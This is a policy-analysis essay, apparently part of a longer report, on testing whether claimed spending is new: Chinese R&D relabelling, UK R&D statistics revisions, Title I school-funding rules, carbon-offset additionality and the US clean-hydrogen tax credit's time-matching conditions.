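The study measures tax revenue lost relative to real research gained. If nobody relabels, this ratio is 0.15 for the credit, compared with about 2.5 for InnoCom. But if firms relabel 24 percent of what they report, as they did under InnoCom, the credit's ratio rises to 4.13.

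An example with invented numbers gives roughly the same ratio. A firm has a base of 20 million yuan, and the credit leads it to raise its real research spending to 20.24 million. If 24 percent of what it reports is relabelled, it reports 20.24 ÷ 0.76, or about 26.6 million. It receives 20 percent of the 6.6 million above its base, worth about 1 million after tax. The government has therefore paid about 1 million for 0.24 million of new research.

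The credit does badly in this case because the firm was already doing about as much research as it wanted. The credit gives it only a small reason to do more, but pays it for every yuan of existing spending that it relabels as research. Under a threshold, the firm gets nothing without a large increase, and inspectors can concentrate on the firms that apply.

This result is simulated, since the economists did not observe a Chinese credit of this kind. They assumed that relabelling would be easier under a credit because the tax authority would have to audit far more firms. When they gave the credit the same deterrent as InnoCom, firms did not relabel at all and the credit was the better policy. The two policies cost the same when firms relabel 13.85 percent of what they report under the credit. Which policy is better therefore depends on how well the government can check for relabelling.

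The simulations also suggest that a larger reward leads to more relabelling. With a threshold of 6 percent for large firms, cutting the special tax rate from 21 to 10 percent raised the relabelled share by almost 10 percentage points. Raising the threshold helped somewhat, because it attracted firms that were more productive and had better research projects.

### What the method needs

Measuring relabelling this way requires detailed records from each firm, which the economists got from tax returns. It also requires a sharp threshold, so that firms just above it can be compared with firms just below. Finally, the renamed money has to come from an account that outsiders can see. If Chinese firms had been able to take it from any part of their budget, the drop in each account might have been too small to notice.

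Even with all three, the method gives an average for a large group and does not identify which firms relabelled. When a single company makes a promise, there is no large group of similar firms to compare. An auditor could still check whether a neighbouring account shrank as the promised one grew. For an AI company, the comparable account would be its records of chip use. The auditor could use a fall to decide which staff and projects to ask about, though it would not prove relabelling.

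### Britain finds 15 billion pounds of research

In Britain, measured research spending jumped because statisticians changed how they counted it. The government had promised to raise total research spending, public and private, to 2.4 percent of GDP, the OECD average when it set the target. The official figure was about 1.7 percent.

In September 2022 the Office for National Statistics (ONS) announced that it had been missing a large part of business research. It raised its estimates by 15.0 billion pounds for 2018, 15.6 billion for 2019 and 16.1 billion for 2020, which took the 2020 total from 26.9 to 43.0 billion (ONS, 2022). According to *Revised business R&D statistics* (2022), a commentary by CaSE, which campaigns for science funding, Britain might already have reached its target.

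The ONS had relied on a survey with a 1980s design, which covered about 5,400 businesses. It found firms for this survey by asking in its other surveys whether they did research. Every large firm received the other surveys, but small firms received them only by chance, and many never did. Mike Keoghan, a senior ONS official, told MPs that the design suited an economy in which big industrial laboratories did most of the research.

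Tax records had shown signs of the problem. British firms can claim tax relief on research, and in 2020–21 they claimed for 11.2 billion pounds more than the survey had found. When the ONS matched the two sets of records, they agreed well for firms that appeared in both. Many of the firms found only in the tax records were so small that the ONS had never surveyed them.

The ONS corrected the figures using a different survey, which asks firms whether they do research but not how much. This survey found many more firms doing research than the main one did, so the ONS scaled up its estimates for each industry and size of firm. It applied the correction to 2018 and kept the growth rates it had already published for other years. The new method therefore raised the estimated amount of research but left its growth almost unchanged.

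### Were the tax claims inflated?

Some people suspected that the tax records were too high and the old survey roughly right. In the Soft Machines blog post *Is the UK economy more R&D intensive than we’ve thought?*, Richard Jones considers whether tax relief had led firms to claim for ordinary business activities such as market research, with help from consultants who took a share of the money. The gap between the tax records and the survey grew from 7.3 billion pounds in 2014 to 16.6 billion in 2018. If the ONS had only overlooked firms doing a steady amount of research, the gap should have stayed about the same. Either small firms' research had grown very quickly or they were claiming for more of what they already did. Jones expected the truth to be a mixture of the two.

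Claims under the scheme for small and medium-sized firms also grew suspiciously fast, from 6.5 billion pounds of spending in 2015–16 to 15.7 billion in 2020–21. The tax authority estimated at the time that error and fraud made up 7.3 percent of that scheme's cost, but that estimate would not include claims that stretched the definition of research without breaking the rules.

In December 2022, an MP on the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee asked whether generous tax relief was encouraging businesses to define more things as research (*Oral evidence*, 2022). Darren Morgan of the ONS replied that this had not shown up specifically in the breakdown by product, but that the returns could be capturing some of it. He added that the largest corrections were in services, particularly software development and computer programming.

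The ONS did not use the tax records to calculate its correction, so inflated claims could not have fed directly into the extra 15 billion. It did use them to check the result, and the Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics, said the comparison gave "robust reassurance". The comparison is good evidence that the old survey had missed many firms, but weaker evidence that everything those firms reported was research, because both sources are self-reports and the ONS accepts that the definition is open to interpretation. A firm that has come to think of routine software work as research could report it that way in both the survey and its tax claim.

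The Chinese method could not settle this. British tax relief grows with each pound a firm claims, so there is no threshold at which to compare firms, and the published totals include no neighbouring account.

### What the later figures showed

The correction was a stopgap until the ONS could run a better survey. According to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Spotlight on Quality Assessment*, the ONS increased the number of detailed questionnaires from 400 to 8,000 and later concluded that a sample of 20,000 businesses would be large enough.

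The higher level persisted in ONS's *Business enterprise research and development, UK* (2025), which put business research at 55.6 billion pounds in 2024, with software development the largest category at 10.3 billion. Much of the rise since 2021 was inflation. In *Total UK business expenditure on R&D increased in 2024*, Rathbone and Young (2025) calculate that spending fell in real terms in 2022 and 2023 and had only returned to about its 2021 level by 2024. The new survey confirms that the old one missed a great deal, but it too relies on what firms call research, so it doesn't rule out some stretching of the definition.

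The figures for earlier years remain less certain. In its statistics on total research spending for 2024, ONS says its data have regained accredited official statistics status only from 2022 onwards, so there is still no accredited figure on the new basis for the years when ministers set the target.

Whether Britain kept its promise depends on the promise's aim. If the aim was to match other rich countries, the revised figure is the right one, because those countries already surveyed far more firms (Italy surveyed nearly 40,000). By that standard Britain had almost caught up, although the OECD average had by then risen above 2.5 percent. But if the aim was to raise research by 0.7 percentage points, from 1.7 to 2.4 percent of GDP, the new method should apply to the starting point as well. That would raise it to about 2.4 percent and the target to about 3.1.

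Stian Westlake, chief executive of the Royal Statistical Society, told the MPs it was "incredibly bad luck" that the revision had brought the figure up to the target. He had feared that the Treasury would use the revision as a pretext to cut public research funding, though it had not done so by December 2022. He noted that the government's original plan had set a longer-term goal of 3 percent.

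## American school funding: the rule that new money must add to old

For more than fifty years, American law has tried to make federal school funding add to existing spending. Title I of the Elementary and Secondary Education Act of 1965 is a federal grant that pays for extra help in schools with many poor pupils. It was worth 19 billion dollars in the 2023 fiscal year, according to *Supplanting or Supplementing?* (Lee, 2026). States pass the money to school districts, the local bodies that run public schools, which get most of their income from state and local taxes. A district could spend the grant on teachers it already employs and use the savings to cut taxes. Congress therefore requires districts to use the grant to "supplement, not supplant" their own money.

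### What the auditors found

Federal regulations barred districts from replacing their own money with Title I from early on, but a district only had to sign an assurance that it would comply. The application form did not ask for the figures that would have shown whether it had. In 1969 two civil rights organisations went through the government's audits and interviewed officials and parents. Their report, *Is It Helping Poor Children?* (Washington Research Project and NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 1969), lists many cases of supplanting:

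- Chicago charged 56,138 dollars of teachers' pay for an after-school programme to Title I. Auditors found that the city's own budget for the programme had fallen by exactly that sum.
- Columbus, Ohio, had set aside local money for new classrooms at six schools. In May 1966 it cancelled that funding and charged 195,551 dollars to Title I.
- Fresno, California, used Title I to buy television antennas for nine schools in poor areas and its own offices, while buying the same antennas for fifteen other schools with local money.

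Chicago and Columbus relabelled costs they had already taken on. Fresno used federal money to give its poor schools what the city paid for at other schools, without relabelling anything.

The worst cases came from segregated schools. In one South Carolina district, state and local money had paid for libraries in all five mainly white schools. Six of the seven black schools also had libraries, but the district had built all six since 1965 with Title I money. The state's director of the programme defended this kind of spending by saying, "You cannot supplant what you have not spent." He had a point if each school was compared only with its own past, because the baseline was zero. But comparison with the white schools nearby shows that the district was using federal money to make up for its own neglect.

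In 1970, largely because of this report, Congress wrote the ban on supplanting into the law itself.

### Three rules and one invented district

The Congressional Research Service's *Fiscal Accountability Requirements That Apply to Title I-A* lists three rules meant to make Title I grants add to other money: maintenance of effort, comparability, and "supplement, not supplant". Suppose a district has ten schools with 500 pupils each and spends 50 million dollars a year of state and local money, or 10,000 dollars per pupil. It now receives a Title I grant of 1 million dollars for its two poorest schools.

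Maintenance of effort requires the district's own spending to be at least 90 percent of the previous year's, and the state checks this every year, according to the Ohio Department of Education's *Allocations and Operations*. The invented district could cut 5 million dollars, five times its grant, and still comply. The next year it could cut another 10 percent from the new level, because each year's minimum is based on the previous year's spending.

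Comparability requires a district to give its Title I schools services from state and local money that are comparable to those in its other schools. Coahoma County, Mississippi, showed the need for this rule in 1967–68, when it spent about 325 dollars of state and local money per pupil in its other schools and 175 in its Title I schools. The rule's weakness is how districts can measure comparability. *Every Dollar Counts*, a Columbia Law Review article, notes that they can use average teacher salaries, or the ratio of teachers to pupils, instead of what they really pay. If one school has 25 new teachers earning 50,000 dollars each and another has 25 experienced teachers earning 80,000 each, the district spends 1.25 million on the first staff and 2 million on the second, yet the two schools count as equal.

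The ban on supplanting applied to each item that a district charged to the grant. The law asked whether the district would have paid for it without Title I, which is a counterfactual question. Since nobody can observe the answer, auditors presumed that a district was supplanting in any of three situations:

- State, local or other federal law required the service anyway.
- The district had paid for the same service with other money the year before.
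- The district gave the same service to other pupils with other money.

The second presumption would have caught Chicago, and the third would have caught Fresno. A district could rebut a presumption by proving that it would have dropped the service without the grant.

Suppose that the invented district wants to pass the whole 1 million to its taxpayers. It could charge existing reading teachers to the grant, but auditors would object because the district paid those teachers last year. Or it could hire new tutors with the grant and cut 1 million from its own budget, evenly across its schools. No law requires the tutors, nobody paid for them last year and no other school has them. Total spending is 50 million either way.

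| Rule | What it compares | If the district hires tutors and cuts its own budget |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance of effort | Own spending, this year and last | Passes: 49 million against a floor of 45 |
| Comparability | Services across its schools | Passes: it cut every school equally |
| Supplement, not supplant | Each item charged to the grant | Passes: the tutors are new |
| Net-increase test | Total spending before and after | Fails: 50 million, when the grant should have made it 51 |

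Each poor school still gains, because it loses 100,000 dollars of district money but receives tutors worth 500,000. The other eight schools each lose 100,000. Congress has succeeded if it only wanted to move money towards poor pupils, but not if it also wanted to spend more on schools, because its money has paid for a tax cut.

### Did total spending rise?

In *Do Federal Grants Boost School Spending?* (2003), the economist Nora Gordon tested whether real districts behaved like the invented one. Comparing districts with large and small grants would not answer this, because districts with large grants are poorer and would raise less local money anyway.

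Gordon got around this by using a quirk in the grant formula, which took its count of poor children from the ten-yearly national census. Grants up to the 1992 school year used the 1980 census, and in 1993 the government switched to the 1990 one. Poverty had changed gradually, but the grants changed sharply in a single year. For each of 7,047 districts, Gordon calculated how much of the change in its grant came from the new census figures alone. About half stood to gain and half to lose. She then followed their budgets for three years, controlling for earlier trends in state and local funding.

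The table gives her estimates of what happened for each extra dollar of Title I money.

| | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local revenue | −$0.20 | −$0.95 | −$1.21 |
| State revenue | +$0.35 | +$0.47 | +$0.25 |
| Total revenue | +$0.98 | +$0.54 | −$0.04 |
| Spending on teaching | +$1.40 | +$0.96 | +$0.12 |

In the first year the grant added to school spending, as Congress intended, and an inspector who checked only then would have reported full compliance. By the third year local governments had offset the entire grant. The sample includes districts whose grants fell, so the result also implies that districts that lost federal money tended to replace it from local sources.

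Gordon warns against relying too heavily on the exact figures, because the new census changed most grants by less than 1 percent of a district's spending, which makes the effects hard to measure. Her margin of error for total revenue after three years is from a loss of about 96 cents to a gain of about 88 cents. The fall in local revenue is more certain, at between 55 cents and $1.88. State aid for particular groups of pupils also rose by 83 cents, possibly because some states used the same census figures in their own formulas, and local governments may have been responding to that money as well.

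The 90 percent floor did not stop districts from replacing old money with new because Title I made up only 2.3 percent of the average district's spending. Even in the 1 percent of districts that relied on it most, it came to just under 10 percent, and any new money was only a fraction of that. GAO's *Disadvantaged Students* (2003), a review by Congress's audit office of how six states checked these rules, concluded that oversight could be improved. But more inspections would not have helped much, because Gordon found that districts generally "comply with the letter of the law".

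Other studies put the offset lower. Gordon cites a 1978 paper by Martin Feldstein, who found that a dollar of Title I raised spending by about 80 cents. He compared districts at one point in time, a weaker method than hers. Cascio, Gordon and Reber (2013), in *Local Responses to Federal Grants*, studied the programme's arrival in the South in the 1960s and estimated that a dollar raised spending by 50 cents in the average district. An earlier version, *Federal Aid and Equality of Educational Opportunity*, put the average at 46 cents, but found that spending rose almost dollar for dollar where districts had little scope to offset the grant. This supports Gordon's account, since a district that raises little local tax can't cut it by much.

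The difference between 50 cents and nothing may come from timing. The South received a large new source of money, whereas Gordon studied small changes to a grant that districts had received for almost thirty years. *The Poverty Gap in School Spending*, a later paper on the programme's introduction, makes the same distinction. Her result is therefore good evidence about what happens to an extra dollar in an established programme, but weaker evidence about what Title I has added since 1965.

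Lee looked at more recent years, from 2008 to 2017, when states had tightened their own funding rules. Districts qualify for an extra part of the grant once 15 percent of their children count as poor, so Lee compared districts just above and just below that line. Local revenue did not fall systematically, but capital spending, mostly on construction, was about 85 dollars per pupil lower in districts just above the line, or 7 percent of the average.

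Neither finding settles much. Crossing the line brought a district only about 8 dollars per pupil, while the estimate for local revenue could be wrong by more than 180 dollars in either direction, so the study could not have detected even a complete offset. The fall in capital spending is more than ten times the size of the extra grant that supposedly caused it, which makes a simple swap implausible. Lee gets a ratio close to one by dividing the fall by the extra grant per poor child, but only about one pupil in six near the line counts as poor. The study is more useful for pointing out that most maintenance-of-effort rules leave out capital spending, so a district could cut its building budget without breaking them.

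### Why Congress stopped checking item by item

Congress acted on complaints about paperwork and bad purchases, not missing money. Districts had to show "what they would have done in the absence of federal funding", as a think-tank essayist put it in Education Week's *Title I Spending Rules Could Use Updating, Influencial Source Says* (2009). A consultant quoted in Education Next's *Tightening Up Title I* said the rule brought her firm more business than anything else. She also described districts that kept paying for poor uses of the grant because they feared any change would look like supplanting.

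The rule also affected what schools bought, because the easiest way for a district to prove that it would not have bought something without the grant was to buy something it did not much want. Gordon reports in *The Best Part of NCLB Reauthorization You’ve Never Heard Of* (Education Next) that schools bought "interventionists" instead of teachers and "supplemental" materials instead of core ones, and were discouraged from spending the grant on technology. This mainly affected schools that aimed the grant at particular pupils, where every purchase had to pass the test. Gordon and Reber (2015) argue in *The Quest for a Targeted and Effective Title I ESEA* that without rules, districts may not spend the money on the intended pupils, but the rules can stop them from spending it well.

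The Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015 ended the item-by-item test. A district must now show that its method of sharing out state and local money gives each Title I school all it would have received without the grant. The New Jersey Department of Education calls such a method "Title I neutral". The invented district could meet this test by giving every school 10,000 dollars per pupil, without having to justify individual purchases.

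This is a better test for the problem the auditors found in 1969. A district that gave a school less because it had a federal grant would fail, however it labelled the spending. The test is also easier to check, because an auditor can read a formula. But it does not cover the total that the district shares out. If the invented district cuts its budget by 1 million dollars, every school gets 9,800 dollars per pupil, and the method is still neutral.

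The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, had proposed weakening or abolishing the ban on supplanting while tightening comparability, so that districts would have more freedom with federal money but would have to distribute their own more fairly. Congress gave districts more freedom but did not tighten comparability. In 2016 the Education Department tried to make up for this by proposing a regulation that would have made districts count all local funding for each school, including actual teacher salaries. *Every Dollar Counts* defends the idea, and civil rights groups supported it. Opponents argued that the 2015 law did not allow it, and Gordon warned in Education Next's *How ED's Proposed Supplement not Supplant Regulations Could Backfire on Equity* that it could hurt the schools it was meant to help. The department did not adopt the regulation, and its 2019 guidance kept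 the neutral-method test. Title 20, §6321 of the U.S. Code still contained the 2015 wording in 2026.

### What a test of the total would need

Maintenance of effort is a net-increase test with a 10 percent allowance. Start-date and counterfactual tests apply to single projects, but this one applies to total spending, so it is hard to evade by moving items between accounts. The allowance makes it ineffective here, because it is several times larger than most of the grants the test protects.

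Raising the floor to 100 percent of spending in a fixed year would stop a district from lowering it by making cuts. The floor would also need to rise with prices and follow the number of pupils. Otherwise inflation would let a district cut its real spending every year, and a district losing pupils would have to keep paying for empty classrooms. The federal government may waive the present rule on grounds that include natural disasters and a "precipitous decline" in a district's resources, according to the South Dakota Department of Education. A stricter floor would bring many more waiver requests, especially in recessions, and each waiver would bring back some of the judgement that the test was supposed to remove.

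Even a strict floor does not stop a district from spending less of its own money than it would have without the grant. Suppose that rising property values would have taken the invented district's own spending from 50 to 52 million dollars, but because of the grant it rises only to 51 million. The grant brings the total to 52 million, the same as it would have been without Title I, yet the district easily passes a 100 percent floor. Gordon could detect shortfalls like this because she had thousands of other districts for comparison. An auditor with only this district's accounts would just see its own spending rise by 2 percent.

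## Carbon offsets and the hydrogen tax credit: two tests of newness

Until 2015, American school districts had to show that they would not have paid for something without their federal grant. The United Nations used a similar counterfactual test for carbon offsets, which are payments for cutting emissions elsewhere. The US tax credit for clean hydrogen instead depends largely on when a power plant started running.

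### How the UN tested a project

In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrialised countries promised to limit their emissions. The protocol's Clean Development Mechanism let them keep part of that promise by paying for cuts in poorer countries. An Indian wind farm might earn one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide it avoided and sell the credits to a European power company, which could then emit that much more. In *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?*, Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025) call the mechanism the world's largest offset programme and expect it to have generated 10.65 billion credits by 2030, roughly equal to the emissions of the United States and Europe in 2019.

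The trade leaves total emissions unchanged only if the wind farm would not have existed without the credits. If investors would have built it anyway, the credits don't reduce India's emissions, but they let the European company emit more. They then waste money, as an unnecessary subsidy would, and also increase total emissions.

UNFCCC's *Tool for the demonstration and assessment of additionality*, a guide from the UN's climate secretariat, therefore set out four steps for applicants:

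1. List the alternatives to the project that the law allows, such as a coal plant of the same size.
2. In an investment analysis, show that without credits the project would be a poor investment, or a worse one than an alternative.
3. In a barrier analysis, show that some obstacle, such as a lack of finance, would stop the project but not every alternative.
4. In a common practice analysis, check whether others already carry out similar projects and, if they do, explain what makes this one different.

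The third version of the UNFCCC tool let applicants choose between the investment and barrier analyses. By 2012 the UNFCCC had added a preliminary step for projects that were the first of their kind.

The investment analysis looks like the most rigorous of these steps. A renewable energy project passed if its yearly rate of return, as calculated by the applicant, was below a benchmark without the credits and above it with them.

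Suppose a wind farm costs 100 million dollars and will run for 20 years, and the benchmark return is 12 percent. The developer forecasts income of 13 million dollars a year after running costs, a return of about 11.5 percent. Credits worth 1.5 million a year would raise it to 13.3 percent, so the project passes. But if the developer privately expects 14 million a year, its expected return is 12.7 percent without credits, and the wind farm is worth building anyway. The developer only had to lower the forecast by 7 percent to pass.

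### Who judged the projects

In India, the environment ministry examined each application first, followed by a UN-accredited private auditor and then the mechanism's Executive Board. The UNFCCC told auditors to check that all the applicant's data and assumptions were reliable. However, the developer hired and paid the auditor, so an auditor known for rejecting projects could expect to lose business.

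Calel and colleagues point out that many applications relied on subjective arguments or left out the data behind their calculations. Even when applications included the data, the authorities could not verify them. The Board also had few resources and faced political limits on rejecting projects that host governments had submitted.

The Indian authorities wanted projects that would contribute the most to the country's development goals, which often meant large wind farms in good locations. Those are the projects investors are most likely to build without help.

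### What the credits paid for

The European Commission paid for *How additional is the Clean Development Mechanism?*, a broad review by Cames and colleagues that Öko-Institut published in 2016. The review examined how well each step of the test worked and then judged the main types of project. Its unfavourable verdict covered 85 percent of projects, according to Agence Europe's *Commission study says clean development mechanism is ineffective*. Only 2 percent had a high probability of bringing additional cuts, according to *New study reveals that the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) is not working* (2017), a post on an energy law blog.

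The 85 percent figure covers projects that were unlikely to be both additional and free of exaggerated claims, so some of them may have been new but overcounted. INFRAS's *Clean Development Mechanism*, a summary from one of the institutes behind the review, states more simply that about eight in ten projects would most probably have happened anyway, particularly wind and hydroelectric plants. Carbon Mechanisms' *CDM critique helpful overzealous and under fire itself* reports criticism of the review. The review also judged types of project, and weak evidence from applicants does not show that their projects would have gone ahead without credits.

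Calel and colleagues looked for direct evidence in 1,346 wind farms built in India between 1992 and 2013, of which 476 were registered for credits. They estimated the wind at each site and its distance to the nearest grid connection, then compared wind farms from the same state and year, which faced the same policies and market conditions. If a subsidised wind farm was bigger, on a windier site and closer to the grid than one built without credits, it must have been the better investment, so it did not need the credits.

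One of their examples is a 91.8-megawatt wind farm at Jangi, in Gujarat, which a developer built in 2011 with support from credits. That same year another developer finished a 7.5-megawatt wind farm ten miles away, without credits. The smaller farm had less wind and was three miles farther from the nearest substation.

By this standard, 257 of the 476 registered wind farms did not need the credits, and they received 52 percent of all credits approved for Indian wind power. If buyers used those credits to emit more, global emissions rose by 28 million tonnes, about as much as seven coal plants emit in a year. A lottery would have sent fewer credits to these wind farms than the UN's test did.

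The method doesn't rely on anything the developer said about its finances. But its three physical features may not capture everything that makes a wind farm worth building, such as cheaper land or loans. Calel and colleagues repeated the comparison within villages, turbine manufacturers and types of developer, and found that a hidden factor would have to match the UN's decisions almost perfectly to overturn the result. The 52 percent is probably too low, because the method finds only the obvious cases.

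The other registered wind farms could have made up for the waste by encouraging more wind power than they were credited for, but only if they had cut 2.12 tonnes per credit, which would mean they had prompted half of India's unsubsidised wind capacity. Calel and colleagues also extend their result to the whole mechanism and estimate 6.1 billion tonnes of worthless credits. That figure is much less certain, because it assumes that Chinese dams and Brazilian factories are like Indian wind farms.

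Offsets outside the UN's scheme have had similar problems. Forest projects earn credits for protecting trees that someone would otherwise have cut down, so their baseline is a forecast of deforestation. *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work for climate change mitigation* (West et al., 2023) compared each of 26 such projects in six countries with a mix of unprotected areas chosen to resemble it. Most projects had not significantly reduced deforestation, and the others had reduced it by much less than they claimed.

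*Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst et al., 2024) combined the most rigorous studies of projects that had received credits for almost a billion tonnes of emissions, about a fifth of all credits issued. It estimates that less than 16 percent of these credits represented real cuts. The figure was 11 percent for cleaner cooking stoves and 25 percent for forest protection, and the paper found no significant cuts from wind power.

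### Factories that made more gas in order to destroy it

The offset scheme's most notorious case involves HFC-23, a by-product of making some refrigerants. A tonne of it traps more than ten thousand times as much heat as a tonne of carbon dioxide. Factories could release it for free, so the UN gave them credits for destroying it.

Suppose a factory makes 1,000 tonnes of refrigerant a year, with 30 tonnes of HFC-23 as a by-product. Without credits it would release all 30 tonnes, so if it destroys them it deserves credits for 30. If the credits are worth more than the refrigerant, the factory raises its output to 1,500 tonnes, which produces 45 tonnes of HFC-23. It then claims credits for all 45 tonnes, although the extra 15 exist only because of the credits.

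According to several studies that Calel and colleagues cite, refrigerant factories in China and Russia ran overtime because the credits were worth much more than the refrigerant.

An auditor who visited such a factory would have seen workers destroying the gas. The fault lay in the baseline, the amount the factory would have released without the scheme. The baseline depended on current output, so the factory could raise it by producing more. A baseline fixed at the factory's output before anyone proposed the credits would have removed the incentive to do so.

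Even so, HFC-23 projects did better than any other type in Probst and colleagues' review, with 68 percent of their credits representing real cuts. This is probably because a factory has no other motive to destroy the gas, whereas a wind farm also sells electricity. Once researchers had identified the problem, regulators could easily stop polluters from using HFC-23 credits. They cannot do the same for wind power, because good and bad wind projects look alike.

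### The Paris Agreement's new credits

The Clean Development Mechanism no longer accepts applications. A new mechanism under Article 6 of the Paris Agreement is replacing it, although governments agreed in 2021 to let in old credits worth an estimated 3 billion tonnes.

In May 2025 the new mechanism's supervisory body adopted a standard under which projects must set their baselines below business as usual and lower them over time. In October it approved its first method for calculating credits, which covers landfill gas. Lower baselines reduce the credits each project earns, so an exaggerated claim does less damage. But a wind farm that investors would have built anyway still deserves no credits, and developers still have to argue that theirs would not have been built without them.

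Opinions differ on how much has changed. Carbon Mechanisms argued that the Paris Agreement is more than a slightly modified continuation of the old scheme. According to an article on the economics website VoxDev, Article 6 and the new Chinese and Indian schemes allow trading under similar rules and risk repeating the same problems. Both may be right, since governments can tighten a baseline without making the counterfactual any easier to observe. Öko-Institut lists uncertainty about additionality and developers' knowing more than regulators among the general faults of crediting schemes.

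### Why hydrogen from clean power can be dirty

Hydrogen could replace fossil fuels in industries that are hard to clean up, such as steel, cement and trucking, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). An electrolyser makes hydrogen by using electricity to split water. This releases no carbon dioxide on site, so the emissions depend on where the electricity comes from.

In 2022 Congress created a tax credit for clean hydrogen, known as 45V after its section of the tax code. The credit lasts for ten years from the day a plant enters service. The amount depends on the emissions from making the hydrogen, and these are the rates, before inflation, for producers that meet rules on wages and apprenticeships:

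| Carbon dioxide per kilogram of hydrogen | Credit per kilogram |
|---|---|
| 2.5 to 4 kg | $0.60 |
| 1.5 to 2.5 kg | $0.75 |
| 0.45 to 1.5 kg | $1.00 |
| Under 0.45 kg | $3.00 |

The jump from one dollar to three gives producers a strong reason to claim that their electricity is entirely clean, much as the Chinese tax break rewarded firms for reaching a threshold.

Suppose a wind farm has supplied a town for ten years, and a new hydrogen plant starts buying all of the farm's power. The town still needs electricity, so a nearby gas plant burns more fuel. Making a kilogram of hydrogen takes about 55 kilowatt-hours. If the gas plant emits 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, each kilogram of hydrogen adds 55 × 0.4, or 22, kilograms of carbon dioxide. That is more than five times the legal limit, even though the hydrogen plant can show contracts for real wind power.

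This resembles relabelling, because the wind farm has a new buyer but produces no more power. The IRS's *Credit for Production of Clean Hydrogen and Energy Credit* (2025), the American tax authority's final rule for the credit, sets out the evidence. One study it cites estimated emissions of nearly 20 kilograms per kilogram of hydrogen in California in 2030, even with a grid that was 82 percent carbon-free. Another found 22 to 40 kilograms across the mainland United States. These figures come from models, but the mechanism is simple. Electricity supply must always match demand, so if nobody builds new clean power, other power plants have to meet the extra demand.

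Some companies objected that Congress had never mentioned emissions elsewhere on the grid. The IRS replied that the law counts "significant indirect emissions" and that ignoring them would violate the law.

### Three conditions

Electricity companies already trade certificates that each represent one megawatt-hour from a particular power plant. Under the IRS rule, a hydrogen producer that wants to count its electricity as clean must buy one for every megawatt-hour and retire it, so that nobody else can use it. An outside verifier checks the records. The certificates must meet three conditions:

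- The power plant must have started commercial operation no more than 36 months before the hydrogen plant entered service.
- From 1 January 2030, the power plant must generate the electricity in the same hour that the hydrogen plant uses it. Until then, the same calendar year is enough.
- Both plants must be in the same region of the grid. Baker Botts, a law firm, notes that the final rule also allows some transfers between regions.

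The 36-month condition is meant to ensure that the power is new. Without the hourly condition, a hydrogen plant might run all night on certificates from a solar farm while gas plants supplied its electricity. The regional condition prevents a plant in Florida from claiming wind power from Texas that could never reach it.

Buying the certificates is optional. A producer without them has to use the average emissions of its regional grid, which usually disqualifies it.

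Suppose two hydrogen plants in Texas both enter service on 1 July 2030. Each buys certificates from a different Texan wind farm, which generates power in the hours when the plant uses it. The first plant's wind farm opened on 1 October 2027, 33 months earlier, so its certificates count and the plant can earn 3 dollars per kilogram of hydrogen. The second plant's wind farm opened on 1 February 2027, 41 months earlier, so its certificates don't count and the plant has to use the average emissions of the Texan grid. If it uses 55 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, it can earn the credit only if those emissions are below 73 grams per kilowatt-hour. The grid emits several times that because it relies heavily on gas, so the second plant earns no credit.

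Certificates can also fail for a single hour of the day. In an IRS example, a plant runs around the clock in 2031 and has matching wind power for 23 hours out of 24. If the owner averages emissions over the year, all 2.4 million kilograms of hydrogen earn 75 cents per kilogram, or 1.8 million dollars. If the owner calculates by the hour, 2.3 million kilograms earn 3 dollars per kilogram, or 6.9 million dollars, and the rest earn nothing. The IRS allows hourly calculation only if yearly average emissions are within the 4-kilogram limit.

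### The exceptions

A plant's start date can be a poor test of whether its clean power is new, so the IRS added exceptions for cases where older plants can supply new clean power or where diverting their power does little harm.

An older power plant that expands within the 36 months can count the extra output. If it grows from 10 to 12 megawatts and generates 40,000 megawatt-hours in a year, two-twelfths of that, or 6,667 megawatt-hours, counts as new. A plant that restarts counts as entirely new if it had been without federal permission to operate for at least a year and did not close in order to qualify. A fossil fuel plant that has recently added carbon capture can also qualify, but the producer must still count the emissions that escape.

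Power plants of any age in California and Washington State can supply hydrogen plants in either state if they meet the hourly and regional conditions. Both states cap total emissions and have targets for clean electricity. If a hydrogen plant takes existing wind power there, the cap limits how much extra gas anyone can burn to replace it. To ensure that a cap restrains emissions, the IRS requires a minimum auction price of 25 dollars per tonne and a charge of at least 90 dollars per tonne for exceeding the cap.

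The exception for nuclear power comes closest to a counterfactual test. Some reactors might close without a new customer, and keeping one open avoids emissions as surely as building a wind farm does. But almost any owner could claim that its reactor was in danger, so the IRS set conditions that it could check:

- The reactor must sell most of its power on the open market or be the only one operating at its site, because those reactors are the likeliest to close.
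- It must have earned less than 4.375 cents per kilowatt-hour in at least two years between 2017 and 2021.
- It must either have a direct connection to the hydrogen plant or have a contract with it for at least ten years.

Even then, only 200 megawatt-hours per hour of operation count for each reactor, because a larger sale would divert power from other customers without making closure less likely. The income condition is the cleverest part, because Congress passed the credit in 2022, too late for any owner to lower its income in those years to qualify. The refrigerant factories, in contrast, could still change the figure that determined their credits.

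The IRS rejected several broader exceptions. Some companies asked it to treat 5 percent of the output of all existing clean plants as new, arguing that wind and solar farms sometimes produce power that nobody can use. The IRS replied that the plants would produce most of that 5 percent at other times. It also refused to treat every reactor with a renewed licence as new, since reactors have consistently obtained renewals and healthy ones are at least as likely as others to seek them.

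### What Congress did next

The original law gave developers until the end of 2032 to begin building a hydrogen plant. U.S. Congress (2025) cut this by five years, so construction must begin before 1 January 2028. The amendment changed only the deadline and left the three conditions alone. An earlier version of the bill would have set the deadline at January 2026, according to the Ammonia Energy Association's *45V*. In September 2025 Rep. Mike Thompson's office (2025) drafted a bill to restore the original deadline.

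The same law restricted the credits for the power plants that hydrogen producers need. Mondaq's *Rewiring Energy Tax Credits For 2026 And Beyond* (2026) explains that wind and solar projects lose their credits unless they enter service before 2028 or begin construction within a year of the law's enactment. Hydrogen producers must so find new clean power just as building it becomes more expensive. H2Tech's *US confirms early sunset for hydrogen tax credits* predicted that the industry would shift towards hydrogen from natural gas with carbon capture, which has a separate credit that the law left largely intact.

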